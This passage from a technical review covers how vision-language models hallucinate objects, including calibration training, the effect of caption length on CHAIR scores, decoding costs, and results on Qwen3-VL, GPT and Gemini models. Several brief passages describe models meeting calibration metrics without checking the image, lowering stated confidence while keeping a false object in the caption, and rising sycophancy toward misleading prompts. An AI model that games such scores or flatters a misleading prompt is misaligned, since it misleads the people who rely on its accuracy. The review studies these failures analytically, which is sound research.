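| LLaVA-1.5-13B, 23,000 examples | 54.6 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 77.8 | 51.0 / 76.6 |
| PaliGemma-3B, 23,000 examples | 51.0 / 76.3 | 52.8 / 79.1 | 47.8 / 74.4 |
| Bunny-8B, 71,000 examples | 44.4 / 74.4 | 44.0 / 75.9 | 40.4 / 73.5 |

Emphasizing image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR-S in all five cases, usually with a small loss of recall. Emphasizing image-positive tokens raised recall in all five cases but raised CHAIR-S in only two, so it mainly makes models name more objects. The paper concludes instead that it increases hallucination.

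Each result comes from a single training run, and another experiment suggests how much such runs can vary. Removing a random 10% of the 150,000 examples lowered CHAIR-S from 57.0 to 52.8, and removing a random 20% lowered it to 50.4, which is most of the drop that reweighting produced (to 48.8). The consistent improvement across models is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

The experiment also cannot show that the model learns anything useful from image-negative tokens. The weights in each caption average 1, so raising some weights lowers the others. The improvement may therefore come from the model learning less from object names, some of which are wrong in the training captions.

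### Better calibration without fewer hallucinations

A model can become better calibrated and still hallucinate just as often. Suppose a model names 100 objects with 80% confidence in each, and 20 are false. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If another model names 100 objects with 100% confidence in each, and five are false, its ECE is 0.05, although it has a quarter as many hallucinations.

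The VL-Calibration results don't settle this distinction, because none of the 13 benchmarks measures hallucination directly. On the closest one, a counting test on simple scenes, the trained 4-billion-parameter model was right 93.5% of the time, the same as the best baseline, and its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035 was slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.025. When Xiao and colleagues reviewed 1,000 answers by hand, visual hallucination was still the main source of confident wrong answers.

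The trained model is much less confident when there is no image. On mathematics questions, removing the images lowered its average confidence from 0.834 to 0.218, while the untrained model's fell only from 0.926 to 0.698.

But its confidence hardly depends on what it wrote about the image. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and asked for the confidence again. They counted how often the probabilities of the confidence scores stayed nearly the same:

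| Replaced part | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Training made the stated confidence less sensitive to all three. The model still had the image, so it could have judged the question from that and ignored a replaced description. This does not justify the lower sensitivity to the answer, since confidence in an answer should depend on what the answer is. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can reach a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking whether the image supports each answer.

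*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state a confidence for its whole answer and for each passage about an object, attribute, count or relation. The reward combines accuracy with two Brier penalties. One applies to the confidence in the answer, and the other compares the confidence in each passage with image annotations or other visual evidence. The model also earns a reward for writing "I am not sure" when most of its attempts at a question are wrong. *SAVOR* tests the model on hallucination benchmarks.

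The passage penalty comes closest to a direct penalty on overconfident words, but by itself it gives little reason to remove a hallucination. Suppose a caption names a dog, a couch and a book, all correctly, and also a cup that is not there:

| Caption | Average passage penalty |
|---|---|
| All four objects at 0.9 | 0.21 |
| "Cup" lowered to 0.3, the rest at 0.9 | 0.03 |
| "Cup" removed, the rest at 0.9 | 0.01 |

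The model can get nearly all of the benefit by lowering its stated confidence while leaving the hallucinated cup in the caption, so the pressure to remove the cup has to come from the accuracy reward. SAVOR also adds all these terms into one reward per answer, so GRPO again gives every token in the answer the same advantage.

Ding and colleagues report that SAVOR reduced hallucinations on InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On the adversarial split of POPE, its ECE was 0.085, compared with 0.272 for ordinary GRPO. Removing either part of the answer's calibration reward made calibration worse but hardly changed accuracy, so the two depend on different parts of the training. The ECE comparison may favor SAVOR, because the evaluation assigns a confidence of 1.0 to any answer without a stated score. SAVOR also processes a cropped part of the image again when confidence is below 0.5, so training alone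 may not account for all of the reduction in hallucination.

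## What the methods cost, and whether they help current models

A caption that mentions fewer objects is less likely to include one that isn't in the image, so a method can lower the CHAIR hallucination score without improving the model's ability to recognize objects. Many methods also slow the model down or need access to its internals, and most tests use models that are several years old.

### Shorter captions and lower recall

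False objects tend to come late in a caption, so shortening the caption removes a larger share of the false objects than of the real ones. Suppose a model captions 100 photographs that contain five labeled objects each. The first half of every caption names three real objects, and in ten captions it also names a false one. The second half names one more real object, and in 40 other captions it also names a false one. Dropping the second half of every caption would remove 40 of the 50 false objects and 100 of the 400 real ones.

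| | Real objects | False objects | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 400 | 50 | 50% | 11% | 80% |
| First halves only | 300 | 10 | 10% | 3% | 60% |

Deleting the second halves cuts CHAIR-S by four-fifths, although the model saw the same things in both cases. Only recall shows the loss.

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured the effect of length on 400 COCO images by changing the limit on new tokens. They also tested VCD and a method of their own. It fine-tunes 32 attention heads that they link to hallucination, and lowers the logits of object words when these heads attend little to the image. These are the CHAIR-S scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the average number of words in brackets:

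| Token limit | Unmodified | VCD | Fine-tuned heads and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0 (49.5) | 29.0 (48.8) | 21.5 (27.9) |
| 80 | 36.5 (60.8) | 38.5 (60.4) | 23.0 (29.6) |
| 128 | 51.3 (84.2) | 51.0 (84.0) | 21.5 (43.7) |

Doubling the limit raised the unmodified model's CHAIR-S by 23 points, a larger change than most mitigation methods achieve. Scores from papers that use different limits are therefore not comparable.

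Captions generated under the same token limit can still differ in length. Sandhu and colleagues report that their method's advantage over the unmodified model grows from 23% at a 64-token limit to 58% at 128, but at 128 its captions are only half as long. The lengths are closer when the new method at 128 tokens (43.7 words) is compared with the unmodified model at 64 (49.5 words). The advantage is then 23% on CHAIR-S and 14% on CHAIR-I. In their main test, recall also fell from 78% to 70%.

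The TokenPenalty paper by Zhang and colleagues lists CHAIR, recall and length for 17 methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including these:

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| VCD | 51.0 | 14.9 | 77.2% | 101.9 |
| OPERA | 47.0 | 14.6 | 78.5% | 95.3 |
| SID | 44.2 | 12.2 | 73.0% | 99.4 |
| CCA-LLaVA | 43.0 | 11.5 | 80.4% | 96.6 |
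| TokenPenalty | 38.0 | 11.7 | 75.2% | 98.2 |
| EAH | 36.4 | 9.9 | 74.9% | 97.7 |
| Reverse-VLM | 35.3 | 9.3 | 75.2% | 70.4 |

Reverse-VLM has the best CHAIR scores, but its captions are 31% shorter than the unmodified model's. Interpolating between the length limits that Sandhu and colleagues tested gives a CHAIR-S of about 43 for an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 that writes 70 words. Length alone could therefore explain roughly half of Reverse-VLM's improvement, although the two papers may score captions differently. Its recall suggests that it does more than shorten captions, since truncation would have removed real objects too. But the table gives exactly 75.2% recall for the unmodified model, Reverse-VLM and TokenPenalty, which is suspicious.

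The evidence for EAH, which replaces attention heads, is stronger. Its CHAIR scores are nearly the same as Reverse-VLM's, but its captions are only 4% shorter than the unmodified model's and it loses almost no recall. CCA-LLaVA, which rearranges the positions of the image tokens, improves CHAIR less but also names more of the real objects.

One way to control for length is to cut every caption at the same point before scoring it. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* cut captions at 64 tokens, and its steering method still had a substantially lower CHAIR-S on four models, with no loss of F1. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) instead combines CHAIR and recall into one score, with a parameter that sets their relative weight. This prevents very short captions from scoring best, but it doesn't show whether a method improved by removing false objects or by adding real ones.

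Length can also bias a test in the other direction. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns against using one benchmark's automatic judge to measure hallucination, because the judge only checks whether a caption mentions a given object. Wordy models mention more objects, so they would seem to hallucinate less no matter how many false objects they add.

### Teaching a model when to stop

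A model ends its caption by choosing an end-of-sequence token. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argue in *Less is More* that training on very detailed captions makes the model less likely to choose it. If a training caption describes an object too small for the model to make out, the model learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can see.

Adding noise to the image made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to stop writing its caption. Adding a second image, or hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption, made it less likely to stop. The decision to stop therefore seems to depend on how the caption compares with the image, not just on the caption's length.

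Their training method preserves this tendency. Suppose a sentence has just ended, and the model gives the end token a probability of 40%, "There" 30% and all other tokens 30%. The training caption continues with "There". Ordinary training raises the probability of "There" partly by lowering that of the end token. Yue and colleagues leave the end token out of the softmax where the caption continues, so the probability of "There" is calculated as 0.3/0.6, or 50%, and training doesn't directly lower the end token's logit. Where the caption ends, they train as usual.

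They compared the result with VCD and OPERA on 500 COCO images. The last column gives the sentence-level FaithScore, which uses other models to check the facts in a caption. Higher scores are better.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Words | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | FaithScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100.6 | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1% | 68.8 |
| VCD | 100.4 | 48.6 | 14.9 | 77.3% | 70.2 |
| OPERA | 98.6 | 47.8 | 14.6 | 76.8% | 72.6 |
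| End-token training | 76.2 | 36.8 | 11.3 | 74.3% | 73.0 |

On CHAIR-S, learning to stop helped about six times as much as OPERA, but it lowered recall by 2.8 points. The two methods were almost equal on FaithScore, so the large lead on CHAIR-S is probably due in large part to caption length.

Yue and colleagues also tried cutting captions after a fixed share of their words, and raising the end token's score during decoding. Both reduced hallucination, but they either helped less or lost more recall than the new training, which lets the model choose where to stop.

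The benefit depends on the model. MiniGPT-v2 wrote 29% fewer words after the training, and its CHAIR-S fell from 38.0 to 27.0 with no loss of recall. For the first LLaVA, recall fell from 64.8% to 57.1% while CHAIR-I improved only from 13.8 to 13.2, so the training mostly just made that model write less.

### Running costs

Training methods cost nothing extra once the model is in use, whereas most decoding methods add work to every token. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, timed several of them on Qwen3-VL-8B. Fa, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Token, Two Fates*, ran a similar test in a paper that mainly covers older models:

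| Method | Time per token, Deng and colleagues | Time per token, Fa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.3 ms | 30.3 ms |
| ICD | – | 33.0 ms (1.09×) |
| VCD | 5.1 ms (1.54×) | 72.7 ms (2.40×) |
| OPERA | 14.3 ms (4.33×) | – |

OPERA's 4.3-fold slowdown is smaller than the seven- to fifteenfold slowdowns in the other tests described earlier. The figures for contrastive decoding also depend on the software. ICD and VCD both run a second pass for every token, yet Fa and colleagues found that ICD added 9% to the running time and VCD added 140%. This may be because a program can process both passes as a single batch, which is faster than running them one after the other. VCD needed only 5% more memory than greedy decoding in this test.

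Some methods also need a second network. Dynamic Logits Calibration scores 50 candidates with CLIP at each step. HALC, a contrastive method that *BTS* (2026) describes, relies on an object detector. ConVis, from the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026), uses a text-to-image model to draw the caption, then compares the model's predictions for the drawing and the original image. If the caption mentions a cup that isn't in the original, the drawing will contain one.

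### What works through an API

Many people reach a model only through an API, which returns text and at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. This rules out most of the methods:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| VCD, ICD, M3ID | The logits of all plausible candidates in two passes |
| OPERA, SID | Logits and attention weights |
| VisSink, FarSight, TokenPenalty | Changes to the attention computation |
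| GACD | Gradients |
| Preference training, end-token training | The model's weights and training data |
| Prompts, length limits, follow-up questions | Text only |

VCD has to compare the model's predictions for the next word of the same caption, given the original image and a noisy copy. Sending the two images to the API in separate requests would not reproduce this, because the requests would produce different captions.

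API users can still try simple changes, such as setting the temperature to zero (where the API allows it) or changing the prompt. Zero temperature gives roughly greedy decoding, which produced the fewest false objects in the tests by Bendre and colleagues. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026), a different prompt lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S from 59.1 to 45.1 and its CHAIR-I from 25.8 to 20.9. A new prompt can also shorten captions, so recall and caption length matter when comparing these scores.

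A user can also check a caption by asking the model about each object in it, since Wang and Lai found that models often answer "no" about objects they have hallucinated. A caption with eight objects would need eight more questions, and some real objects would be removed because the model wrongly answered "no" about them.

### Newer open models

A method's gains on one model often shrink or disappear on another, even within the same family. On the multiple-choice test by Chen and colleagues, AvisC improved LLaVA-1.5 by 12.0 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 3.8 at 13 billion, while ICD's gain fell from 6.4 points to 0.5. On the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

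Deng and colleagues ran one of the few tests on Qwen3-VL, from November 2026. They compare VCD with their own method, SEED, which strengthens the image's influence when the model's entropy follows a certain pattern. VStar is a benchmark of questions about small details in large or crowded photographs.

| Model | Method | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | HallusionBench | VStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
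| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 90.3 | 86.4 | 58.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VCD | 91.7 | 86.3 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SEED | 97.4 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 90.9 | 88.0 | 54.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VCD | 90.6 | 87.4 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | SEED | 98.5 | 90.4 | 54.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | None | 91.3 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | VCD | 86.2 | 76.4 | 43.7 | 42.4 |
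| Llama-3.2-11B | SEED | 91.1 | 83.3 | 46.4 | 57.6 |

VCD improved only two of the 12 hallucination scores, counting POPE's popular split, and lowered accuracy on VStar by 8 to 19 points. A method that helped LLaVA-1.5 can therefore make a newer model much less accurate.

SEED's results on the random split of POPE are too good to reflect better vision alone. If the score of 98.5 covers all 3,000 questions, the model's answers differed from the labels about 50 times. But a model with perfect vision would answer "no" to the roughly 140 questions whose "yes" labels Neuhaus and Hein found to be wrong.

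The POPE scores may also leave out some answers. For Llama-3.2-11B on the adversarial split, Deng and colleagues count 1,137 wrong answers out of 3,000, including 610 in an invalid format. That would make the accuracy 62%, but they report 85.0%.

### Hallucination in GPT and Gemini models

Outside researchers can't apply token penalties to proprietary models, but they can measure how often these models hallucinate. In August 2026, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, published UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about images. About 1,000 of them test whether the model describes objects correctly. These are the hallucination rates on that part, in percent:

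| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | 34.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.0 | 28.6 | 30.0 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 31.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5 | 23.3 | 28.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 26.5 | 35.5 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 27.3 |

All the newer models did better than LLaVA on average, mainly because they made fewer attribute errors. Within each family, the later version was no better or only slightly better than the earlier one.

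The hallucination rates are probably too high. They come from an automatic score that relies partly on a GPT model. Compared with human judgments, the score had a recall of 90.5% and an F1 of 0.683, which implies that only about 55% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. The score also penalizes long answers. When Zhou and colleagues checked each claim separately, Gemini was not much more prone to fabrication than GPT.

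Zhou and colleagues used an automatic search to find misleading additions to the prompts and images. Over the whole test, the additions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 29.8% to 36.5% and GPT-5.2's from 28.2% to 34.2%.

UniHall includes no Claude models, and OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. *MarrBench* (November 2026) tests more recent models on classic vision tasks such as tracing outlines and finding defects. Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. The three confidence intervals overlap. Some of the errors resemble hallucinations, though the scores are not hallucination rates. On a scanned document, GPT-6.1 Sol labeled headers as body text, which is an attribute error. On a photograph of a circuit board, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol found only one of two defects, which is an omission.

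### Errors in long chains of reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a false statement about the image can cause errors in every later step. Deng and colleagues marked the false passages in 270 reasoning chains. Most of these passages were in the first 20% of the text, whereas captions usually mention nonexistent objects late, possibly because a model starts its reasoning by describing the image and then draws conclusions from the description.

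They also compared 763 chains with hallucinations to 465 correct ones, all from Qwen3-VL-8B. Entropy rose by an average of 0.245 at the first false token, compared with 0.012 at a random token in a correct chain. This comparison exaggerates the difference if false passages tend to start at content words, because many random tokens are easily predicted word endings or articles. Content words from correct chains would be a fairer control.

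When entropy rises by more than 0.25 in one step but is still below its average so far, SEED adds a summary of the image to the model's internal state for two steps. If the average is 0.6, a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 triggers this correction, but a rise from 0.1 to 1.5 does not. The rule therefore excludes the largest jumps, even though Deng and colleagues associate large jumps with hallucination.

On M³CoT, a test of multi-step reasoning about images, SEED raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 78.2% to 80.0%, which is about 20 more correct answers out of 1,110 questions. VCD lowered it to 77.7%. SEED added only 5% to the running time. Adding SEED's image summary at random steps would show whether the timing matters.

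UniHall offers an independent comparison of the same model with and without written reasoning. These are the hallucination rates for two versions of MiMo-VL-7B, in percent:

| Version | Reasoning | Existence | Attributes | Relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | No | 21.5 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| Supervised training | Yes | 18.5 | 31.0 | 35.5 | 29.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 19.5 | 34.4 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
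| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 21.0 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 29.6 |

Reasoning reduced attribute errors by about five points in both versions. Its effect on existence and relation errors was small and inconsistent, so it helped the model most in checking the details of objects it had already found.

At all four sizes of InternVL3.5 in Zhou and colleagues' results, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning hallucinated objects no more often than the ordinary instruction-tuned version. For objects, this does not support their suggestion that such training can make models less faithful to the image. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a misleading prompt, did rise by 8.5 to 10 points at three of the four sizes.
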